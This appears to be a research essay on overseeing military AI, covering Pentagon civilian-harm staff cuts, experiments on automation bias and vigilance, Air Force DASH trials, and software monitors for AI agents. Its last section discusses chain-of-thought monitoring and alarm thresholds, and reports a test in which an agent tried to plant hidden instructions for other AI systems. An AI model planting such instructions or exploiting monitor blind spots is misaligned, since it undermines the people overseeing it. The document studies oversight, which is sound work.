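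Those conditions have worsened in the United States. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to replace the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and said publicly that he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* counts the firings among the measures that weakened protection for civilians. Early in the Iran war of 2026, Hegseth announced further cuts to the lawyers who advise commanders, according to Zougla's *Ο Χέγκσεθ αγνόησε τις προειδοποιήσεις στρατιωτικών κλείνοντας το γραφείο εποπτείας των αμάχων*, a Greek news report.

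The dismissals show that a law can protect a lawyer's right to give advice without protecting the lawyer's job. Brigade lawyers can still object to a strike, but they have seen lawyers at the top of their reporting line dismissed. It is reasonable to infer that some now object less often, though no published research has measured this.

### Why the Pentagon created civilian-harm staff

Legal review had not prevented a long series of mistaken strikes. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, estimated in 2021 that US operations had killed more than 20,000 civilians in two decades of counterterrorism wars. In 2018 Congress told the Pentagon to write a policy on civilian harm. The Pentagon published an action plan in August 2022, after press investigations of botched airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report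 Revealing Violations*. The article's author works for the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), an advocacy group that wants Congress to restore the program.

CIVIC found that the department had hired more than 160 people for this work by the end of 2024. Most of the roles fell into three groups. Civilian environment teams mapped where people lived and which buildings and services they depended on. Red teams challenged the assumptions behind a planned strike, to counter the habit of reading new evidence as confirming them. Assessment cells received reports of harm, worked out what had happened and looked for patterns.

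These roles are closer to an AI monitor's work than anything a commissar did. If a targeting tool wrongly labels a clinic as a warehouse, an environment team might catch the error from its own map before the attack. A red team could ask what else the building might be, while an assessment cell would learn of the mistake only after the attack. None of these teams would need to know how the software works.

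The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes how the center, which opened in 2023, trained staff, collected lessons and supported the regional commands. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, brought red-team and civilian-environment analysts into its targeting process for Operation Poseidon Archer, a campaign of strikes in Yemen. The center also helped Central Command assess whether a person harmed in a US operation was a civilian and advised it on how to interview that person.

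The staff in the commands worked for their commanders and had no veto. The department's policy chief, its chief financial officer and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chaired a steering committee above them. The center belonged to the Army. The staff therefore had expert help from outside their command, but no outside superior who could do much if a commander ignored them.

### What the inspector general found

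The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, published its evaluation of the plan on 13 May 2026. The inspectors assessed all 133 actions in the plan from October 2024 to September 2025. They requested documents from the services, commands and intelligence agencies, visited the protection center and the Joint Special Operations Command, and met with nine outside organizations.

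The 133 actions belonged to 11 objectives. These called for a steering committee, the protection center, changes to doctrine and training, better knowledge of civilians in targeting, fewer misidentified targets, standard reporting with a shared database, procedures for assessing harm, guidance on responding to it, work with allies through security cooperation, rules for multinational operations, and dedicated posts.

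In February 2025 the inspectors judged seven objectives mostly complete and four partially complete, though their appendix lists six and five. By July they rated all 11 at risk because parts of the department had stopped work. None of the objectives was complete when the plan ended that September.

"Mostly complete" was a generous label. An action counted as mostly complete if more than half of the organizations responsible had finished or were on course to finish by the deadline, and an objective counted if more than half of its actions were complete or mostly complete. If every action had the same number of organizations, an objective could therefore qualify with just over a quarter of its individual tasks done or on course. For example, the main text describes the database as on track for first use in October 2025, but according to the appendix, testing with users had found it unusable.

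Some of the trouble started before the Trump administration. Slow hiring delayed many organizations, and the steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, in the plan's last year. The committee also relied on organizations' reports on their own progress. The Joint Staff, which supports the Joint Chiefs, replied that it had verified the commands' reports, but policy officials refused to let the inspectors use the tracking tool or observe a committee meeting. The program's second reporting line was therefore weak even when the program had money and political support.

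The inspectors measured whether the department carried out its plan, not whether the plan reduced harm. GAO had recommended in 2024 that the department set goals and measures for the plan's effect, and the department declined. As a result, nobody can compare error rates between commands with full teams and commands without them. The evidence that the program was useful is mainly what commanders and their staffs said about it.

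### What commanders said about the staff

The inspector general's evaluation attributes several warnings to the Joint Staff and the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations. Officials said that cutting the program would reduce commanders' knowledge of the battlefield and raise the risk of civilian deaths and failed strikes. They added that hitting the wrong target wastes munitions. In its comments on the draft, the Joint Staff asked the inspectors to attribute these warnings only to the Joint Staff. The final text names both, so it is unclear how much of the wording came from the commands.

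ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* provides more direct evidence. In early 2025 Hegseth offered commanders three options: cut 65% of the staff but keep the program running, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish the program. None chose to abolish it. Nine chose the first option, and the two who led the nuclear and cyber commands rejected all three and asked to keep the full program.

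The nine may have wanted a cut smaller than 65%, but Hegseth did not offer one. Central Command pressed to keep all 16 of its staff in the program. In a memo that ProPublica reviewed, it said the program had "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal."

Leaders often defend their own headcount, so these answers are not neutral. But the new defense secretary clearly wanted to cut the program, so a commander who found the staff a nuisance could easily have gotten rid of them. No commander did, even though commanders usually dislike outsiders who slow them down and *National Review* had predicted in 2022 that civilian-harm staff would do so. This is the best available evidence that such monitors can work beside a commander without disrupting command. It is weaker evidence that they prevented deaths, since no published account describes a strike that a commander called off on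 their advice and that later proved to have been aimed at civilians.

### The cuts and the department's reasons

The protection center had about 40 people in January 2025, including contractors, and nine by the end of September. The Department of War's annual report calls this a reduction of about two-thirds, but its figures show a reduction of more than three-quarters. ProPublica reported that the program shrank across the department from a little under 200 people to around two dozen, some of them part-time, by the time the Iran war began. Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that nine of the program's ten staff there had moved to other posts, leaving one, according to Stars and Stripes. His total of ten doesn't match the 16 in the earlier memo, perhaps because the memo counted vacant or part-time positions.

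Officials gave several reasons. The Army's acting secretary called the program redundant in a February 2025 memo. Current and former officials told ProPublica that Hegseth considered the focus on civilians "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". Elbridge Colby, the department's policy chief, told the inspectors that the center and related policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. The department's spokesman said a review would match the program to changing needs and available resources, and that the department remained committed to minimizing civilian harm. The Pentagon said it would integrate the work into the combatant commands, according to natoaktual.cz, a Czech news site summarizing a Politico report.

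Lawyers, intelligence analysts and targeting officers already had duties to protect civilians, which gives the redundancy argument some weight, but they were all in place during the strikes that led to the 2022 plan. Dedicated staff were supposed to do what the others had no time for, such as mapping a neighborhood's clinics or comparing errors from month to month. The promise to move this work into the commands is also hard to reconcile with the commands' own losses.

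Cost is a weaker reason. ProPublica's sources said the whole program cost about $80 million a year and the center $7 million. Congress provided $11.6 million for fiscal 2026 even though the department had asked for cuts. CIVIC could not determine whether the money had reached the program.

Colby proposed a partial revival in April 2026, with 70 full-time people. The center would move from the Army to the Joint Staff, and all regional commands could rebuild their teams. Several officials told ProPublica that the commanders supported this. The inspector general's recommendations were still unresolved when the evaluation came out in May.

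### Whether AI took over the work

After the cuts, The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* claimed that Hegseth had replaced the fired staff with AI. It based this on The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), which drew on the center's then-unpublished annual report. The Intercept's article describes staff cuts and new AI tools in the same period but does not establish that the tools replaced the staff.

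The annual report describes two tools that the center developed. One adds a layer of civilian data to Maven, so that officers planning strikes can see civilian sites on the same map as their targets. The other is a prototype AI assistant, which the center made by adding its own reference material to Ask Sage, an AI platform the Army uses. In an exercise by the XVIII Airborne Corps, a pilot version helped the civil affairs staff validate information about the civilian environment in 97% less time. Three other Army corps then asked for access to improved versions.

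At that rate, a check that had taken ten hours would take 18 minutes. But the annual report gives no accuracy figure, and an assistant that quickly confirms an outdated map makes the error harder to notice. The staff were checking the kind of information planners use before an attack, a narrower task than some coverage implied. They were not investigating whether an attack had killed civilians, the work that suffered most when the assessment cells lost their people.

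The department may still gradually come to rely on these tools in place of specialists because it has fewer of them, and the annual report says the pilot saved scarce staff time. The published evidence for such a shift consists of an exercise and some requests for access. If this happens, the assistant will itself need a monitor, but the specialists best able to recognize its mistakes have left.

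The cancelled database matters more for AI monitoring than the assistant does. It would have stored every command's assessments and investigations of civilian harm in a standard format. Measuring how often a targeting tool misidentifies buildings requires such records, because they show what a strike hit. The Army stopped paying for the database in 2025, and the center began looking for a temporary replacement on existing platforms.

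### Monitoring with one person left

Central Command's air campaign in Yemen in spring 2025 killed 153 civilians and wounded 243, according to a Pentagon count reported by ProPublica. The Yemen Data Project, an independent group, counted at least 238 killed. More than a year later, Central Command still had 15 cases from the campaign to review, an official told The Intercept.

It is unclear whether the cuts contributed to these deaths. The campaign took place while the program was shrinking, so some staff were probably still at work. Hegseth had also let commanders approve strikes without higher authorization, according to the Daily Herald. The staff cuts and the change in approval rules could each have raised the toll, as could the speed of the campaign or the quality of intelligence.

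The effect on reviews is easier to trace. In May 2026 a senator asked Cooper whether Central Command had looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran, and Cooper said it had not. Five days later, according to Just Security, he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend looking into the reports and had matched only one, the strike on a school in Minab, to a US attack. A weekend leaves little time to interview witnesses or compare satellite images from before and after each strike.

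Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran. If a proper review takes one person two weeks, a reviewer working 50 weeks a year would need 12 years to get through 300 cases, and a team of ten would need a little over a year. A fault in a targeting tool could persist for most of that time before anyone saw a pattern.

Southern Command, which covers Central and South America, had no way to receive such reports. The Intercept reports that when Airwars tried to submit evidence about the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026, the Pentagon eventually told it to send the material to the protection center. The fire-alarm monitoring that McCubbins and Schwartz described works only if someone responds to the reports.

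### What made the monitors useful

Monitors most clearly need early access to planning. According to the center's annual report, analysts joined Central Command's targeting process for Poseidon Archer. During the 52-day campaign in Yemen in 2025, the center drew up a plan to reinforce the assessment cell, but the operation ended before anyone deployed. A monitor who has to be requested, approved and flown in will miss a short operation, and a unit can adopt a new AI tool in much less than 52 days.

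The evidence is mixed on whether the center could examine operations afterwards. The annual report says the center studied the Yemen campaign through interviews with people from the commands. But a defense official told The Intercept that the center was "boxed out" when it tried to examine strikes from the campaign. Both accounts may be true, because people can give interviews about general lessons without handing over strike records, which a monitor of AI systems would need.

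Commanders' support made the staff's work possible and may yet save the program. One official told ProPublica that it would be "dead" without the combatant commanders. But neither their support nor the law protected the budget, which others controlled. The law requires the department to run the center and assigns the center specific tasks. Colby argued that the center complied because it still had full-time staff. The inspectors replied that it also had to be able to do the work. The department would find it harder to comply with nine people if the law required a minimum number of monitors in each command, or provided money that could be spent only on them.

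The best evidence for the value of a second reporting line comes from military lawyers. Dickinson's interviews suggest that having their own professional hierarchy gave them confidence. The civilian-harm staff had only the steering committee, which stopped meeting after December 2024, and a center that belonged to the Army, whose leaders wanted to abolish it. A stronger outside superior could plausibly have kept more of the staff in place, but this is an inference. The dismissal of the top military lawyers counts against it, because the same defense secretary could also remove the people at the top of that line.

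### What changes when the monitor watches an AI system

Commissars were there largely to deter and report treason. That purpose depends on monitoring a person who has loyalties and fears punishment, and it has no clear counterpart for a program that labels vehicles. But if a monitor has to countersign every target that a tool proposes, the unit loses time, just as it did when commissars had to countersign commanders' orders.

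Legal advisers work mainly by persuasion. They can succeed with good arguments and a commander who listens, because the commander may apply a good objection to the next ten strikes. An AI monitor also needs a way to reach whoever can correct the software.

Most of the civilian-harm program applies directly to AI systems, because its staff checked the results of the whole targeting process. If an assessment cell finds that a strike hit a clinic, it has found an error, whether an analyst misread a photograph or a model mislabeled it. To determine which happened, the cell would also need the AI tool's logs, which the 2022 plan did not provide for.

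Red teams were meant to stop people from settling too early on one reading of the evidence. A staff officer can make the same mistake after seeing a label that an AI system gives with high confidence. A red team can challenge that label much as it would a person's opinion, but it needs evidence from a source other than that system.

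## Experiments on people who supervise machines

Experiments can measure how well people catch a machine's mistakes, because the experimenters decide when the machine will fail and count how many failures each participant catches. The record of military lawyers and civilian-harm staff can't show this, because nobody counted the errors they missed. Most participants in these experiments have been students or online volunteers, and only a few studies have used soldiers.

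### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen searched radar screens for submarines for hours at a time and seemed to miss more of them as the watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to measure the decline. A pointer moved around a blank dial in small steps, one per second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, it took a double step that the participant had to report. Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) reports that 25 men took the test for two hours and missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last.

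Most of the loss came early. Half an hour of rest between half-hour watches prevented it, and immediately telling participants whether they had caught each signal also helped a great deal. A unit can easily copy the rest periods, but immediate feedback is harder to give because nobody may know that day which of a tool's labels were right.

In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani found that people on a long watch get worse at telling signals from background, become more reluctant to report what they see, and have more lapses of attention. People miss even obvious signals during these lapses, so a clearer display would do little to prevent such misses.

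Supervising vehicles is more varied than watching a dial, but people still lose focus. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), by Mary Cummings and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 30 people supervised simulated vehicles for four hours. The software needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and they were distracted almost half the time. But four of the five best performers were also distracted for more than a third of the session. The second-best performer scored only 1% below the best by looking back at the screen periodically. Short, regular checks may therefore work about as well as constant watching, provided that the vehicles can wait for input.

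Rare errors are hard to catch even in a short session. For *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

This means that as an AI system improves, a reviewer becomes more likely to miss each error that remains. If Wolfe's figures applied to a tool that labels vehicles, reviewers would miss 16 errors per 1,000 labels at a 10% error rate, and 3 per 1,000 at a 1% error rate. The better tool is still much safer. But a unit that assumed its reviewers still caught the same share of errors would expect them to miss fewer than 2 per 1,000 labels.

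### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgment.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports an experiment with 80 students in a simulated cockpit. All of the students had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce a problem, students with the aid noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, about 65% of the students with the aid followed the recommendation.

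People watch a machine less closely when its reliability is constant than when it varies. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had 24 volunteers fly a simulator while software monitored the engines. Participants whose software was equally reliable throughout caught about a third of its failures, compared with about 80% for those whose software alternated between higher and lower reliability. This is a problem for monitoring because a unit will put the most trust in a tool that has worked well for months.

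In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a military task. Each participant classified ten pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture, and part of the aircraft was obscured. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

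People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving advice from an algorithm. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the middle group to beginners in other fields, who often know enough to feel confident but not enough to see the limits of their knowledge. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested had less effect, raising the rate by under two percentage points.

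These figures show how often people changed their minds, but not how often the advice led them to a wrong answer. Many participants had good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, when guessing would give 2.5. Following an algorithm's advice does no harm to the accuracy of someone who is guessing, but it might make an analyst who can tell the aircraft apart less accurate.

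Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making decisions.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

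Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. Both rates include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and participants' background and trust in AI.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets volunteered in return for a small course bonus and took the test three years after the public did. They were also better at the task, answering 77% correctly in practice compared with the public's 52%, and people who can identify an aircraft themselves need an algorithm less. Practice scores made no significant difference in the model, though five practice rounds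 give only a rough measure of skill.

The two groups had similar measured rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, but these figures are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues counted a participant as averse if the advice was correct and the participant did not switch answers. Their 516 cadet rounds roughly match the total number of easy rounds in which cadets had advice from an algorithm, so they appear to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the algorithm agreed, where not switching isn't aversion.

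Cadets paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser, human or machine, had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The difference was negligible for the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. In a unit, relying on such descriptions would be useful if they came from a monitor's error counts but risky if they came from the supplier's marketing material.

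The experiment could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation. Omission is the error that matters when a targeting tool overlooks a missile launcher. The cadets also took a median of only 12 minutes, so they finished well before the point at which Mackworth's participants began to miss more signals.

### How many systems one person can watch

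Fan-out is the number of systems that one person can supervise at once. Robotics researchers, among them Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, developed the measure in the early 2000s for people who control several robots:

Fan-out = (time a system can safely run unattended ÷ time each check takes) + 1

If a system can run safely unattended for 9 minutes and a check takes 1 minute, the fan-out (the number of systems one person can supervise) is 9 ÷ 1 + 1, or 10. After checking one system, the person has 9 minutes to check the other 9 before the first needs attention again.

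This leaves no spare time, and it works only if the systems take turns. Suppose instead that each system needs attention at random times, on average 9 minutes after its last check, and that checks vary in length but average 1 minute. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about two minutes before the person gets to a system. With five systems, the average wait falls to about half a minute. But some waits can be much longer. If enemy jamming sets off alarms on all ten systems at once, the last one waits about nine minutes.

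People also need time to switch between systems. If the person needs a minute to recall what each system was doing before starting the check, a visit takes two minutes and the fan-out drops to 5.5. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Paul Mitchell, 2008) found that adding realistic delays reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. The largest delay came from operators not realizing that a drone needed them. Even when the software handled nearly everything and operators dealt only with exceptions, delays of this kind reduced the number by 36%.

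Some field trials have used far more than ten machines. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran exercises in which one commander directed a swarm of more than 100 air and ground robots. Julie Adams and colleagues (2023) estimated that the commander was overloaded only about 3% of the time. However, the commander was giving the swarm broad instructions, which is easier than checking the robots' work. The estimate also covers only workload, not how many of the robots' mistakes the commander missed.

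How long an AI agent can safely run unattended depends on what it is allowed to do. An agent that drafts supply reports can go unchecked for hours, so one person could supervise hundreds of them. An agent that can delete files on a network might do serious damage in six seconds. If each check takes one minute, its fan-out is 1.1, so it needs a person's full attention or a software block on deletion. Even if each person supervised ten agents, 300,000 agents running at once would need 30,000 supervisors on every shift.

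### Explanations and deciding first

Explanations often make people more likely to agree with a machine without making them better at judging it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had online workers judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. When the AI explained its answers, participants were more likely to accept them, whether right or wrong.

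An explanation can help if it makes the AI's output easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with 731 people, in which an AI suggested routes through mazes. In hard mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when checking them took much less effort than solving the maze. This suggests that a targeting tool would do better to link each label to the photograph and intercept behind it than to give a paragraph of reasoning. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which similarly concluded that designs work best when they make users verify the output independently.

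Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. Some participants had to make their own decision first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply received a suggestion with an explanation, but they liked these designs less.

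Participants in the aircraft experiments also gave their own answer before they received advice. A targeting system would normally show its label first, so the results may understate how often people would follow it.

### Training, second checkers and planted errors

People check a machine more after they have seen it fail. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid fail in training looked at more of the evidence before accepting its diagnosis than those who had only heard that it could fail. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it.

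In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues tested in one experiment whether training and a second crew member reduced errors. Training that focused on automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Two-person crews did no better than individuals on either kind of error. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on a second checker. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors independently, together they miss 4%. If both wait for the same alarm, they may still miss close to 20%. A second checker is most likely to help if they examine the raw evidence before seeing the machine's answer.

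Rare errors are hard to find, and planting extra ones can help. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into luggage scans and then tells screeners whether they caught them. In laboratory work published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. A unit could plant wrong labels among those its monitor reviews, as long as software removed them before anyone acted on them.

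Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many real errors a monitor misses. If a monitor catches 30 of 40 planted errors in a month, the estimated catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 59% to 87%. If the monitor also found 15 real errors that month, there were probably about 20 in total, of which the monitor missed about five. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. They may be harder, because people can plant only the kinds of errors that someone has already thought of.

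### Separating the operator from the monitor

Very few experiments directly test whether a unit should give monitoring to someone other than the operator. In the closest one, a second experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants who watched the engine software without also having to fly caught nearly all of its failures. This supports giving the job to someone with no competing task, but Mackworth's participants had no competing task either and still missed more signals as time went on. A dedicated monitor would probably need short shifts and something to do during them.

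*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a non-experimental paper, distinguishes doing a task with an AI system from overseeing that task, and argues that organizations must assign oversight explicitly. In its framework, an operator may still check single outputs, while developers study the system's behavior over time. Most of the experiments above concern single outputs. Attention span matters much less to someone who reviews a month's results in one sitting, but experimenters have hardly studied that work.

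### The Air Force's DASH trials

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has tested AI planning tools with serving personnel in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The tools are for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. Software teams watch crews of these managers, then build tools for them over about two weeks in Las Vegas. Most of the published results come from press releases by Deb Henley, a public affairs official for the wing that hosts the trials.

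The first DASH sprint concerned which actions against a target are possible, permitted and desirable. The colonel in charge said that machine support dramatically reduced decision time and improved decision quality (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*).

In the second sprint, held in the summer of 2025, crews with and without AI tools chose weapons for targets, and the organizers measured speed, quantity and quality. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the tools gave recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as crews working alone. The tools were about as accurate as people. In one case only 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, though a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%.

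Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team that led the trials, gave a more cautious account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three. That is only about three times as many options, so he may have been describing a single problem. Some of the software's options would not have worked. He described one that matched a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without allowing for cloud.

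When software generates options quickly, the crew has more of them to check. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, a crew would need 50 minutes to check 300 options, three times as long as Claude's operators took to plan without the software. If 70% of the options were valid, 90 of the 300 would be unusable. In practice, a crew would check only the options the software ranked highest, so the crew would also depend on the ranking.

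The third sprint, in September 2025, added British and Canadian operators and moved on to planning complete courses of action, such as a bomber's route with refueling and support. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the best tools produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of these plans were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. These figures compare the best software with typical human performance, and Henley does not give the number of crews or explain who judged the plans.

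The organizers also watched for hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trials, said his team saw none. No errors were planted, so it is impossible to tell how many the team would have caught. The sprint also did not fully test the weakness Claude had described, because the simulation could not properly include weather. Staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand for the crews to deal with.

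DASH measured speed and counted errors, but only errors in the options. The published results don't include how often a crew with an AI tool accepted a bad plan, rejected a good one or overlooked something the tool had left out. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and said that working with them increased her trust. Judging whether crews' trust rose by the right amount would require the missing counts.

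These counts will matter more if crews do less of the planning. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund described a future in which the computer makes, sorts and ranks all the recommendations and a person makes the final decisions. A crew that no longer builds its own plans is more likely to commit an error of omission by failing to notice a good option that the computer missed.

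Later trials have not filled the gap. Henley (2026) reported in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that a larger version in May 2026 combined several tools and included members of the Space Force. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing but that early trends showed much faster decisions. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a two-week trial with a Space Force member in charge of the crew. It mentions data on operators' workload but gives no count of their errors. The Air Force Research Laboratory collected performance data during the second sprint, so it may be able to publish the missing figures.

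### Fear, fatigue and the missing field test

Laboratory participants are usually rested and safe. A study by Harris Lieberman and colleagues (2002) is an exception. It tested 68 US Navy SEAL trainees during "Hell Week", after about three days of severe sleep loss, cold and physical stress. Their vigilance, reaction times and memory deteriorated badly, and caffeine restored some of the vigilance. The trainees were not supervising a machine, but someone monitoring an AI system on the third night of an offensive would face the same problem.

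The effect of danger is harder to predict. Someone who knows that a mistake could kill people may check a label twice, or may have so little time that accepting it seems the only choice. Over-reliance is also an issue in the Patriot and Minab cases, but investigators had no comparison group.

No published experiment has placed a dedicated monitor in some working units and left similar units without one. A military exercise would be a reasonable place to try this. Organizers could assign monitors to units at random, plant the same errors in every unit's tool and count how many reached the commander. To detect an increase from 60% to 80% in the share of errors caught, they would need about 80 planted errors in each group if the errors were independent. Errors within a unit are not independent, because the same tired people handle all of them, so the organizers would need more errors and, above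 all, more units. With too few units, one good sergeant could account for the whole difference.

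## Software monitors and what agents have done under observation

People start to miss signals within half an hour of watching a dial, and an AI agent can take thousands of actions a day. Software therefore has to check most of what agents do and pass doubtful cases to people. In 2026 developers and a British government institute described several cases of agents doing things nobody had asked them to do. Most of these agents were in tests or training, but the accounts are the best public evidence of what happens when software monitors agents and how long people can take to find out what the agents did.

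### What the software examines

A software monitor can check an agent's inputs before the agent uses them. It might warn that new images look unlike the training images, or search incoming documents for hidden instructions planted to redirect the agent. In July 2026 tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent tried to plant such instructions for other AI systems to find, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

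The simplest check on outputs is a fixed rule, such as blocking any proposed target within 300 meters of a listed hospital. Staff can test such a rule and know what it will do, but it catches only the problems its writers foresaw, and it fails if the list is out of date. A separate AI model can look for a wider range of problems, for example by judging whether the cited intelligence supports the proposed target. But it will make mistakes, and if it is a copy of the agent's model, it is likely to miss the same problems the agent does.

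Some harm appears only across a sequence of actions, such as small fuel transfers that together strand a battalion. To detect it, a monitor may read the whole history of a task. This takes more computing power, and the warning comes later because several steps must happen before a pattern appears.

Many language models also write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can search this text for signs that the agent is about to break a restriction, and may give a warning before the agent does so.

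### From the alarm to a person

Many monitors score how suspicious each action or sequence of actions looks and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The software may then log the alarm, alert someone while the agent keeps working, pause the agent until someone responds, or block the action. If an alert does not pause an agent that takes 5,000 actions a day, and a person needs 20 minutes to respond, the agent will take about 70 more actions before they do.

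The person who receives an alarm needs to see the original order, the agent's inputs and the actions that led up to it. They then decide whether the alarm is real and record the decision. Without that record, nobody can count the false alarms or choose a better threshold.

The operator can usually judge an alarm fastest because they know what they asked the agent to do, but they also want the task finished. A unit could let operators dismiss alarms on routine work and send a copy of every dismissal to the monitor, who would notice if someone had dismissed 40 alarms, each within a few seconds.

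### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent takes 5,000 actions a day, 5 of them faulty, and a software monitor flags 90% of the faulty actions and 2% of the sound ones. On average, the monitor raises 4.5 real alarms a day and about 100 false ones. Only about 4% of its alarms are real, even though it classifies 98% of all actions correctly.

This happens because sound actions outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1. If 500 of the 5,000 actions were faulty, the same software would raise 450 real alarms and 90 false ones, so 83% of its alarms would be real.

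Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more faults through. The table compares the monitor above with a stricter setting that flags 60% of faulty actions and 0.2% of sound ones. It assumes one minute of human review per alarm.

| Setting | Faults flagged per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 4.5 of 5 | 100 | 4% | 1 hour 44 minutes |
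| Strict | 3 of 5 | 10 | 23% | 13 minutes |

The strict setting saves about 90 minutes of review a day but misses 1.5 more faults, so the sensitive setting takes about an hour of review for each extra fault it catches. That is worthwhile if the agent nominates targets, but may be too much if it formats supply reports. With 300 such agents, the sensitive setting would keep about 65 people busy every day and the strict one about eight.

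Alarms can be worth reading even when 96% of them are false. A reviewer who read 104 random actions each day would encounter a fault about once every ten days, while one who reads the 104 alarms encounters 4.5 faults a day. But it is hard to keep looking carefully when nearly every alarm is false, and Wolfe's experiments showed that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. If reviewers miss 20% of the real alarms, the unit catches 3.6 of the day's 5 faults.

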